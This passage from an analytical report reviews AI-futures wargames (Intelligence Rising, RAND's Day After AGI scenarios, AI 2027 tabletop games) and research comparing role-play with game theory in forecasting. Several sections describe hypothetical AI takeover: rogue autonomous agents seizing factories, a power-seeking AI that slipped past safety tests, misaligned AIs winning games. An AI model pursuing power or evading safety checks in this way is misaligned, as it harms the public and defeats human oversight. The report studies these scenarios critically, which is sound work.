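The designers don't claim that the game predicts the future. In *Exploring artificial intelligence futures*, a 2019 survey of methods that led to the game's development, Avin wrote that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that several can widen the range of futures people consider and so reduce surprises. Avin and colleagues defended unlikely endings for the same reason. They suggested that in their free-play games, about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 percent likely. They also told players in every debriefing that the game assumes faster progress than many experts expect.

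Results built into the game's design matter much less if the purpose is to explore and teach. A fire drill is useful even though it assumes a fire. Similarly, players can practise negotiating under pressure or discover a gap in their treaty even if the race was certain from the start.

Using the same sessions both to teach and as evidence creates a problem. CSER wants the game to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students, to teach them lessons from research on AI governance, and to study how they think about such situations. Seeing a lesson in play adds no support to the research behind it if the designers built that lesson into the game. Making a risk feel more plausible is also close to the effect that Levine feared.

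Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but the game can't validate that alarm, because its design makes companies race. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to Washington to help the Trump administration see that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. He may be right that coordination is needed, but showing it takes evidence from outside the game.

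It is also unclear how well the game teaches. CSER says participants complete surveys before and after playing, and it promised academic papers based on this work "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mentioned forthcoming work on the game's effect on participants, but that evaluation, by Lara Mani and colleagues, does not appear to have come out by October 2026. Mani helped create the online version, so she would not be a fully independent evaluator. Such surveys could still test Levine's fear directly by asking people, before and after they play, how likely they think a race or an attack is.

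## Exercises by RAND and the AI Futures Project

RAND started publishing results from a series of exercises about advanced AI seventy years after its social scientists first played the Cold War Game. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, all the players act as members of one government, whereas in Intelligence Rising they act for rival governments and companies. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, runs an exercise that is more like Intelligence Rising but adds a player who acts for the AI systems.

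### Four meetings about a robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one RAND scenario, which began in spring 2025. A run takes two hours, and participants don't need to prepare. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Participants represent the interests of their post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

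1. An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions.
2. The group discusses its aims and a set of options that its "staff" has prepared, and recommends a course to the president.
3. The expert returns with a new development, usually for the worse, and the group discusses what to do now.
4. The facilitator asks the group to reconsider its first advice. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

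The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the group learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, which don't communicate and whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

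In the first turn, participants' advice depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, participants also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have penetrated.

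In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Participants mainly recommended developing the ability to analyse AI systems and attacks quickly, giving critical infrastructure secure communications and backups, and writing a detailed response plan before any such crisis. All four groups also said cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that a private channel to Beijing should exist beforehand.

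Only two of the four groups discussed how the public would react, and neither could agree on what civilians should do. Some participants thought civilians might destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. All four groups recommended responses that required coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but participants in only one pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to arrange it. The other three groups missed this basic flaw in their plans, which is a good reason to run a scenario more than once.

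### How much the four runs can support

Smith and colleagues report as a leading result that identifying the attacker is important, but this largely follows from the exercise's design. The scenario withheld the attacker's identity, and the organisers asked participants how they would respond to the uncertainty. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because it suggests that a wrong guess about the attacker in the first days could be hard to reverse. A planner who prepared for each kind of attacker separately could miss this.

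The long list of desired capabilities needs similar caution, because RAND's notetakers were looking for capabilities and plans that would help, and participants didn't have to say what they would give up to pay for them. With a fixed budget, a group might have had to choose between backup power and a new office for analysing AI.

The mix of participants also varied widely between groups. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues combine the four discussions by theme, so readers can't tell whether the officials gave different advice from the analysts. The contrast between senior officials and Stanford undergraduates in the nuclear games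 of the 1960s suggests that participants' backgrounds could matter.

Smith and colleagues call their findings "an initial view" and acknowledge making small changes to the scenario and options between runs. RAND analysts chose the key issues after watching the sessions and reading the notes. They want many more runs before they judge which policies are best. They also plan to replay the scenario with some of the missing capabilities supplied, such as rapid identification of the attacker. This would be a better test of whether a capability helps than asking people whether they want it.

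### Racing China or reaching an understanding

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario in the series, one that bears more directly on the AI race. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

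Participants disagreed about what being first to AGI would bring. Those who thought AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who put safety first would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding, or entente, with China. Ideas for helping American companies included investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data.

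The race models compared earlier give each competitor one set of payoffs, but here people advising the same president disagreed about the payoffs. In effect, they were arguing over whether the United States was above the level of enmity at which deploying becomes better than waiting, as in the earlier example from Intelligence Rising. This suggests that intelligence about what AGI can do might change a government's policy more than any change in its values would.

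The exercise is weaker evidence about how often officials would choose to race. It opens with a Chinese crash programme on a 12-month deadline, so a race already appears to be well under way. Participants also gave their beliefs and advice in the same discussion, so some may have settled on a policy first and then found a belief to justify it. RAND could test whether beliefs shape the advice by telling some groups that the first AGI brings a lasting advantage and others that rivals will catch up within months.

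A third scenario concerns a race for biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups hurry to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, and debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The main danger in this scenario comes from what people do with AI, so slowing the leading laboratory would not necessarily stop the race for weapons.

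These three scenarios account for 20 runs. In autumn 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives the total as "hundreds". Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction, so RAND has no obligation to report how accurately the games predicted events.

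### European cabinets and other exercises

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the crisis they faced, in which criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

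Acting against the developer therefore meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. The officials also could not independently assess the model, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so anyone could download and run it. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use against the attacks.

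Participants spent much of their time arguing about whether the incident was a national crisis, so they wanted governments to agree beforehand on when an AI incident becomes one. They also wanted governments to use public funding and contracts to get information from developers. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. The American groups in Robot Insurgency were more willing to involve a rival, but they were facing a rogue AI that threatened everyone, while the European officials were facing criminals. Detailed intelligence about the criminals' attacks could help an adversary as well as an ally.

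Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging futures it considers, though it calls its findings preliminary.

Some organisations outside government have used wargames to test their own plans. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement met in Warsaw to play through the arrival of AGI. According to *AGI animals wargame*, moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their campaigns. Mass mobilisation worked poorly once governments cracked down on unrest. Even if the organisers chose those shocks, the session could show the campaigners that their usual methods depended on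 a fairly calm and open political system.

### A player for the AI

Participants in the AI Futures Project's exercise play different sides. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for developers, lists the American president, China and the head of a leading AI company among the roles. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement of a session at a community space, adds the company's safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when a contested action's result is uncertain. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months, and a session takes three or four hours.

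The games usually start in April 2027 of the project's own scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Players decide how to respond to the race and the theft, but because both are part of the setting, the games can't show how likely either was.

The AI's goals come from a distribution that includes aligned goals (those that fit what its developers intended), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two, so the person playing the AI doesn't simply choose them. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler recalls that his turn as a misaligned AI began with a roll of the dice. This method stops a player from making the AI hostile merely because it makes a better story.

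But the designer still has to decide which outcomes the dice can produce and how likely each one is. As a hypothetical example, suppose two-thirds of rolls give a misaligned AI, and such an AI takes over in half of its games, or a third of all games. If only one roll in six gives a misaligned AI, takeovers fall to one game in twelve, even though nobody has played differently. The total number of takeovers is therefore weak evidence about the real world. Comparing how people behave with an aligned AI and with a misaligned one would be more useful.

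The AI's role is hard for a human to play realistically. Adler, who played it, noted that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence, which could make the AI too weak in the game. The facilitator's rulings could also make it too strong, for example by letting it persuade people too easily.

### The games behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project used games to prepare its best-known publication, *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) write that "approximately 25 tabletop exercises" informed the story, along with feedback from more than 100 people, trends in AI and their own experience. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome at first. The first ending they kept was a race that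 goes badly, and they then wrote a more hopeful one in which development slows down.

The number of games doesn't show how much they support the story, because "informed by" games can mean different things. If China had stolen an AI in 20 of 25 games with different players and no prompting, the games would give some support to the theft in the story. If it had happened once and the writers found it convincing, the idea would have come from a game, but its inclusion would rest on the writers' judgement.

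Unlike RAND, Kokotajlo and colleagues say their aim is predictive accuracy, and their claims have dates, so readers can check them. They point to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which they say got many things wrong but foresaw several developments, including American export controls on AI chips. The scenario is evidence about his judgement as a forecaster, but it doesn't show that playing games improves forecasts, because nobody compared it with a forecast he made with the help of games.

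Later games can't independently confirm *AI 2027* either, because they start from a point in its plot and Ω Labs recommends it as background reading. A group that has just read about a race and is asked to continue it will probably produce something similar. Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*, so Levine's old worry that a vivid story starts to feel probable applies to readers in high office as well as to players.

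The project would like to build an online version and eventually have millions of people play it, with language models taking the other roles. This could produce thousands of games from the same starting position, which isn't possible with four-hour sessions that need a facilitator.

### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

One participant has described playing two versions of the exercise, each with a different government that was unusually competent and worried about AI. This report relies on that person's account of one session of each version. Confidentiality rules prevented the participant from revealing their role in the second.

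In the first session, the United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the cautious power and considered both disaster and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected the real parties to act, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had far more computing power and influence. If talks failed, it could expect to win the race, though at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had no comparable threat or reward to use with an American government that didn't care about the risk. It couldn't even win over partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington.

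This is a plausible explanation of why the leader's willingness to pause might matter more than the follower's. Most race models treat restraint as each side's own decision about speed or safety, and leave out the leader's power to get others to pause too. Two sessions can't establish this, though, and the AI's goals also differed between them. In the second session the AI was strongly power-seeking within some ethical limits, and safety tests missed the problem because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. If the dice had produced a more benign AI in the first session, the humans would have had an easier task whoever led the talks.

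China also had little time to catch up or build a coalition, because the second session began about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. It might have obtained a deal if the session had started earlier or its player had been bolder.

The first session resembled what the project now recommends. "AI 2040: Plan A", an essay the project published in 2026, proposes that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios. The session's assumptions included an American government able and willing to lead such a plan, so the session doesn't show that the plan is achievable. It does suggest that if the American government is unwilling, a willing Chinese government may not be an adequate substitute.

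In the second session, non-nuclear missile strikes also destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips, which suddenly made Taiwan, where most of them are made, even more important. Few people would list this consequence in advance. If Taiwan's monthly output equals 3 percent of the world's stock and strikes destroy 80 percent of that stock, the same output equals 15 percent of what is left. An attack meant to slow a rival's AI could therefore make a war over Taiwan more tempting, and a modeller could work out when it would.

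### One government in the room

The table compares these designs with Intelligence Rising.

| Exercise | Who plays | Length | Who adjudicates | Record | Times played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RAND's Day After AGI** | 10 to 16 people, as advisers to one US president | 2 hours, two turns | Nobody; the second turn is fixed in advance | Notes of the discussion, which analysts sort by issue, capability and plan | 4, 6 and 10 times for the three scenarios described |
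| **RAND Europe and partners** | 15 to 20 officials, as one cabinet | Two turns | Nobody; the second turn is fixed in advance | Report on the issues and priorities discussed | 3, once in each country |
| **AI Futures Project** | People playing governments, a company, the AIs and others | 3 to 4 hours | Facilitator, with dice | Accounts by individual participants | About 25 games informed *AI 2027* |
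| **Intelligence Rising** | Teams for two governments and two companies | Usually 4 to 5 hours | Facilitator, with dice | Forms for 17 games, some client reports and facilitators' memories | 43 in the published review |

RAND's exercise isn't a game by Schelling's definition, because only one group makes decisions. Suppose one group in Robot Insurgency advises the president to send the fleet towards Taiwan and another advises calling Beijing. Both receive the same news about the AI agents a week later, but neither ever learns how China responded, such as whether it took the mobilisation as preparation for war or whether anyone answered the call.

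Participants can still argue about what China would do, and experienced officials may guess well. But their guess is an American expectation about China, and no participant gains anything by proving it wrong. All four groups wanted China's cooperation, but none had to bargain for it. A person playing China might suspect that the story of a rogue AI was a cover for an American cyberattack, or might demand a concession on Taiwan before shutting down a single data centre.

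Repeating the exercise doesn't solve this problem, because more runs would teach RAND much more about what Americans recommend but nothing more about how Beijing responds. The European sessions had a similar gap. The officials complained that they depended on what FlowGPT's developer chose to disclose, but they all played cabinet members, so none of them had to decide how much the developer would disclose.

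RAND could put a second group in another room to play China and use each group's decisions to write the other's next briefing. Its social scientists did much the same in 1955. The new players would probably still be Americans imitating Chinese leaders, which has the weakness Bloomfield saw, but they could at least refuse an offer that the first group expected them to accept.

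## Tests of role-play against game theory in forecasting real decisions

The officials in RAND's exercises had to guess how China would respond, because nobody was playing China. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested how good such guesses are. He compared three ways of predicting what the parties decided in real conflicts whose outcomes he could check: ordinary judgement, the judgement of game theorists, and simulated interaction, in which people play the parties and their joint decision is the forecast.

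*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with the case of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity firm that wanted to know how its rivals would behave in a new wholesale market. Its executives role-played those rivals but ignored the result because it clashed with their beliefs about the market. A manager later said that the role-play "had already foretold the future" and that game theory had been no help. Like the well-known correct predictions from crisis games, this is a single remembered success, whereas Green's experiments also counted the wrong forecasts.

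### From a briefing to a scored forecast

Green gave all his forecasters the same descriptions of six conflicts and, for each conflict, the same list of three to six possible decisions. He chose conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, and disguised most of them. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School (not the Armstrong of *Racing to the Precipice*) had already run role-plays of four of the six conflicts, and Green used those results.

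One of the four was a pay dispute in American football in 1982. Armstrong wrote the briefing from two magazine reports published before negotiations began. The players' union wanted 55 percent of the clubs' gross revenue, and the owners refused to concede any fixed share. The union put the players' existing share at 25 to 30 percent, while the owners put it at nearly 45. The players had struck for six weeks in 1974 and gone back to work without a contract.

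Students using unaided judgement read the briefing and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same by email, knowing that Green wanted to test forecasts based on game theory. In the simulated interactions, two people played the owners' side and two played the union. Each side's instructions said that it believed its own statements and regarded the other side's as "hogwash" and propaganda. The four then negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and matched the result to an option on the list.

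The players did strike, and Green scored a long strike as the right answer. Six of the 10 simulated interactions had ended in one. Only 5 of the 17 game theorists had predicted it, and only 5 of 38 unaided forecasts were correct. The table shows the spread of the game theorists' answers and one rater's later score, out of 10, for how useful each option would have been as a forecast.

| Option | Game theorists who chose it | Usefulness |
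|---|---|---|
| **Long strike:** half or more of the regular season's games missed | 5 | 10 |
| **Medium strike:** less than half missed | 5 | 8 |
| **Short strike:** only preseason games missed | 5 | 4 |
| **No strike** | 2 | 0 |

Fifteen of the 17 game theorists therefore expected a strike, so an owner who consulted them would have had good reason to expect one too. Their forecasts average 6.5 out of 10 on this rater's scores. But an option picked at random would average 5.5, because three of the four options are strikes.

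Even the right answer is debatable. Each team played nine of its 16 games, missing slightly less than half the season, so on a literal reading the strike was a medium one. On that reading, the game theorists would still have 5 right answers out of 17, and the simulated interactions at most 4 out of 10.

The instructions may also have made a strike more likely, since people told to dismiss the other side's case will find it hard to settle. The game theorists could read the same instructions and allow for them, so this doesn't fully explain why they did worse. But some of the credit for a good forecast may belong to whoever wrote the roles.

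### The results for six and eight conflicts

Across the six conflicts in the 2002 study, 64 percent of the role-play forecasts were right, compared with 37 percent for game theorists and 28 percent for unaided judgement. Picking at random would have scored 27 percent.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one. The new ones were an employee's grievance about her pay grade, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

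| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Artists' sit-in at a museum** | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| **Football pay** | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| **Selling appliances in supermarkets** | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| **Telephone takeover** | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| **Investment in a steel plant** | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
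| **Employee's grievance** | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| **Euphrates water** | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| **Nurses' pay** | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 (354) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

The averages give every conflict equal weight. Pooling the forecasts instead changes little, with simulated interaction right 66 times out of 105 and the game theorists 29 times out of 101. Simulated interaction also came first in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than the game theorists, the chance of it beating them in all eight would be only about 1 in 256. Scoring the football strike as medium would lower simulated interaction's average to between 54 and 59 percent.

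Few people expected these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists, 40 percent for simulated interaction and 30 percent for novices.

A single simulated interaction still predicted the wrong decision almost four times in ten. The most common result of the 10 to 22 sessions on each conflict was much more reliable. It was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the most common answer among game theorists.

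### Why the 2002 figures differ

Published accounts of the 2002 study put the game theorists' accuracy at 37, 28 or 26 percent. Most of the difference between these figures comes from one case, the Panalba conflict, in which the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a controversial product. Consumers had an interest in the decision, but nobody played them, so there was no other side to deal with. On this case, the game theorists were right 84 percent of the time and the role-players 76 percent.

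Armstrong's *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) excluded the Panalba case because role-play is meant to simulate interaction between parties. Without that case, game theorists scored 28 percent, students using unaided judgement 27 percent and role-play 61 percent. The game theorists' advantage over the students had come from Panalba. Green's 2005 article also excluded Panalba and gave only half a mark for the answer "either A or B" in the supermarket conflict, which lowered the game theorists' score to 26 percent.

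The figures for all eight conflicts also differ slightly between the working paper and the published article. The working paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), reported 102 forecasts by game theorists, 31 percent of them right, and 357 unaided forecasts, 32 percent of them right. The published article has 101 and 354 forecasts. Green excluded one ambiguous answer by a game theorist, which probably explains the difference in the number of game theorists' forecasts.

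Armstrong had a sensible reason for dropping Panalba, but he did so after seeing the results, and it was the only conflict in which the game theorists had forecast better than the role-players. The case may show when knowledge of game theory helps. The economist Herbert Gintis has argued that people behave much as the standard theory predicts in anonymous markets, but differently when they deal with each other directly. Panalba's board could follow its own interests without facing the people it might harm. One case can't establish the pattern, but an AI laboratory deciding privately whether to release a model may be closer to Panalba than to a pay negotiation.

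### Whether interaction makes the difference

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested whether role-players did well because they thought harder about each side's position, which a planner could also do at a desk. They asked people to consider how each party would see a conflict and then predict the decision. Over nine conflicts, 27 postgraduate students at a naval school were right 31 percent of the time and 103 undergraduates 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for chance. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

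Participants in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are also role-thinking when they discuss what China might do. The naval students' score is a reason not to rely on such guesses, though officials who have spent years dealing with Beijing may do better.

General expertise is unlikely to be enough. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found the experts little better. Experts did improve when they followed a procedure. In Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), they took these steps:

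1. Each expert listed as many similar past conflicts as possible.
2. The expert noted how each one resembled and differed from the present conflict, and rated the similarity from 0 to 10.
3. The expert matched the outcome of each past conflict to an option on the list.
4. The researchers took the outcome of the highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts using unaided judgement. Experts who had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time, about as often as simulated interaction. That figure is based on only 23 forecasts, and the researchers found the subgroup by comparing several. In 44 other cases, experts could not think of any analogy.

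The fourth step mattered because the experts knew useful things but were poor at turning them into a forecast. In 22 cases, experts made a prediction that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25 percent of those predictions were right. Applying the rule to the same experts' analogies gave the right forecast 45 percent of the time.

Together, these studies make it likely that something about acting out the conflict improves the forecast. They don't completely isolate the effect of interaction, because the role-players worked in groups and most of the other forecasters worked alone. In the analogy study, experts who consulted colleagues did no better than those who didn't, which hints that group discussion isn't enough to improve forecasts. A cleaner test would have some groups act out the roles and others discuss the same conflict as outsiders.

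### Objections to the experiments

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published Green's 2002 article with several commentaries and his reply. Erev, Roth, Slonim and Barron, and separately Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better with other kinds of conflict. Green looked for published applications of game theory to real conflicts and chose three new cases that resembled those conflicts. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26 percent on the earlier cases to an average of 39 percent on the new ones, ranging from 0 percent on the takeover case to 75 percent on the Euphrates case. Simulated interaction averaged 63 percent on the same three cases.

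Green deduced which conflicts game theorists would prefer, though, rather than letting them choose. Armstrong says he had asked them to propose cases and got no answers. He also checked whether the original conflicts were unusually hard to judge, which might have exaggerated role-play's advantage over unaided judgement, and found that the advantage was about the same on easy and hard conflicts. Green acknowledged that eight conflicts are a small sample.

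Some forecasters might have remembered how a case ended, so Green asked whether they recognised any. He excluded a game theorist who had recognised the artists' sit-in. One role-player recognised the steel investment, but didn't recall the decision or discuss it with her group. Others may have recognised a case without saying so, and the football briefing named the real league. But the game theorists worked in their own time and could have looked things up, so unreported recognition would probably have helped them more than the students, who worked in a classroom.

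Marking forecasts only as right or wrong can also be unfair, as the football strike shows, so Green had five raters judge how useful each option would have been. The ranking stayed the same, with simulated interactions averaging 6.6 out of 10, game theorists 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

The most serious objection is that the study tested game theorists' judgement rather than game theory itself. Green emailed 558 people, and the 21 who sent usable forecasts spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Six others refused because they thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to these problems, and one wrote that his work aimed "not to predict what shall happen" but to help a player act optimally. Five students who had taken courses in game theory read the forecasters' descriptions of their methods and rated how far each had applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10.

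Green had defined game theory in his study as what game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), his reply to the commentators, he argued that game theory's forecasting accuracy was a fair subject for research, and that its other uses may be ill founded if it can't forecast. By 2005 he conceded that there was no sign that any of the game theorists had built a formal model, and that one could reasonably say game theory itself remained untested.

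That concession limits what Green's results imply for race models. They give good reason not to rely on a game theorist's prediction of a negotiation after an hour's work, but they don't show whether the equilibrium of a carefully specified model would have matched the outcome. His suggestion that other uses of game theory depend on forecasting goes too far, because a race model can explain one mechanism correctly even if nobody can use it to predict what a particular company will do.

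Armstrong's defence of the study carries less weight than a neutral reviewer's would, because he had supplied much of the data and was a leading advocate of role-play. He also says he expected reviewers to reject such surprising findings, so he got the editor's permission to promise Green that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. To his credit, Armstrong published this arrangement himself.

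His argument that the design favoured the game theorists is reasonable, since they were volunteers with their reputations at stake, and some of the students may not have taken the exercise seriously. But the result still needs to be replicated by someone with no stake in it. Green carried out the follow-up studies from 2004 to 2011 himself, alone or with Armstrong. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by the foreign-policy group fp21, finds strong evidence for some forecasting tools but describes much of the research as immature.

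### Bueno de Mesquita's formal forecasts

Unlike Green's game theorists, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita builds a formal model of each problem. He asks experts which parties have a stake in a decision, what each party wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. He then uses a computer program to work out how the parties will bargain. He doesn't ask the experts for a prediction, because he thinks they are reliable on facts but not on judgement. Green and Armstrong's results give this view some support, since their experts did better when a rule turned their knowledge into a forecast.

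Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's record is the best evidence that formal models can predict political decisions. According to the magazine profile *The New Nostradamus*, he has made more than 2,000 predictions, and the CIA compared his model with its own analysts. Stanley Feder, a former senior CIA analyst, said the agency had tested the model on scores of issues before the events took place and found it accurate 90 percent of the time. Nobody could therefore have adjusted the model to fit the outcomes.

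The figure is hard to interpret without the questions. If nine out of ten governments in the test kept their existing policies, someone who always predicted no change would also score 90 percent. Comparing the model with the analysts on the same questions would address this, provided both had to be equally specific. An outsider checking the claim would need every forecast, the alternatives open at the time and the rule for calling a forecast right.

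Other pages also repeat the claim without adding much evidence. The Hoover Institution carries the same quotation from Feder word for word, so the two pages count as one source. Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game*, an introduction to a 2009 talk by Bueno de Mesquita, repeats a 90 percent success rate as his own claim. It lists successes such as the 1998 Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, but no failures. His papers that made forecasts before the event are better evidence, because readers can check everything in them.

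Bueno de Mesquita's *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) directly compares a new model with several alternatives on European Union data. The new model did best on most of the tests. This comparison is a fairer test than a list of successes, but he designed both the model and the tests, and one critical variable hardly varied in the data.

Feder's and Green's figures don't show whether a formal model forecasts better than simulated interaction, because they come from different sets of questions. Ninety percent on the CIA's issues may have been easier to achieve than 62 percent on Green's conflicts. A direct comparison would require testing both methods on the same unresolved disputes.

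### How far the results apply to an AI race

Role-play had no clear advantage over game theorists or experts using analogies in the Euphrates dispute, the only international crisis among Green's eight conflicts and the closest to a race between states. Two military governments were moving troops to their border when Saudi Arabia called them together. Nine of the 10 role-plays correctly ended with Syria agreeing to release more water, but 6 of 8 game theorists and 11 of 12 experts also predicted this.

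The forecasters also chose from lists of possible outcomes, which Green wrote after the conflicts had ended, except in the football and nurses' disputes. The actual outcome was therefore always on the list. Nobody can write a list for an AI race that is sure to include the actual outcome. A method that is better at picking among four known options may not be better in a game with free play, where the outcome may be something no player or referee has thought of.

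Role-play is also harder to apply to a long race than to a single decision. Green's groups played for 30 to 90 minutes and usually had one decision to reach. Suppose that a race depends on five decisions in a row, and that a game predicts each one correctly 62 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will predict all five correctly only 9 percent of the time. In practice, an early mistake would also leave the players making later decisions in a situation that never arises. *Limits of Prediction* (2019), an article in the CIA's journal, says that even the most seasoned analyst "regresses to throwing darts" when forecasting a wholly new development or change over a longer period.

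Novel technology poses a different problem, because someone has to decide what it does. The four people in the football role-play could produce the outcome themselves, since failing to agree meant a strike. Players in an AI game can't settle by negotiation whether a cyberattack would cripple a data centre or whether a new system is safe, so a referee decides. Green's experiments had no referees whose accuracy he could measure, so his results support the bargaining between teams in Intelligence Rising, but not its dice or its technology tree.

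The other methods have trouble with novelty too. An expert may have direct experience of an arms-control negotiation, but not of a rival about to deploy decisive AI. The choice of analogies can then determine the answer. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called the global warming alarm movement. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed". Organisers will collect false alarms if they define an AI race as a technology panic, and rivalries if they define it as an arms race. Users of Bueno de Mesquita's method must know who the parties will be and what they will want, which is feasible for next month's vote but not for a crisis in several years.

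A game can still be useful when its most common result is wrong. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. The estimated chance that the contract would be cancelled was 12 percent from unaided judgement and 42 percent from role-play. Both figures implied that an agreement was more likely, but the contract was cancelled. Anyone who had seen the role-play figure would have had good reason to prepare for cancellation. For a government that fears a runner-up attack, a similar warning might be worth more than a correct guess about the most likely outcome, but only if organisers ran enough games to tell 42 percent from 12.

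The results apply best to a small decision expected fairly soon, such as whether two laboratories will let in each other's inspectors. Organisers could write down the options beforehand, run ten sessions with different players and seal the outcomes until the laboratories decide. They could also ask game theorists for a forecast from an explicit model, which Green's volunteers never supplied.

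## How players and rules change a game's outcome

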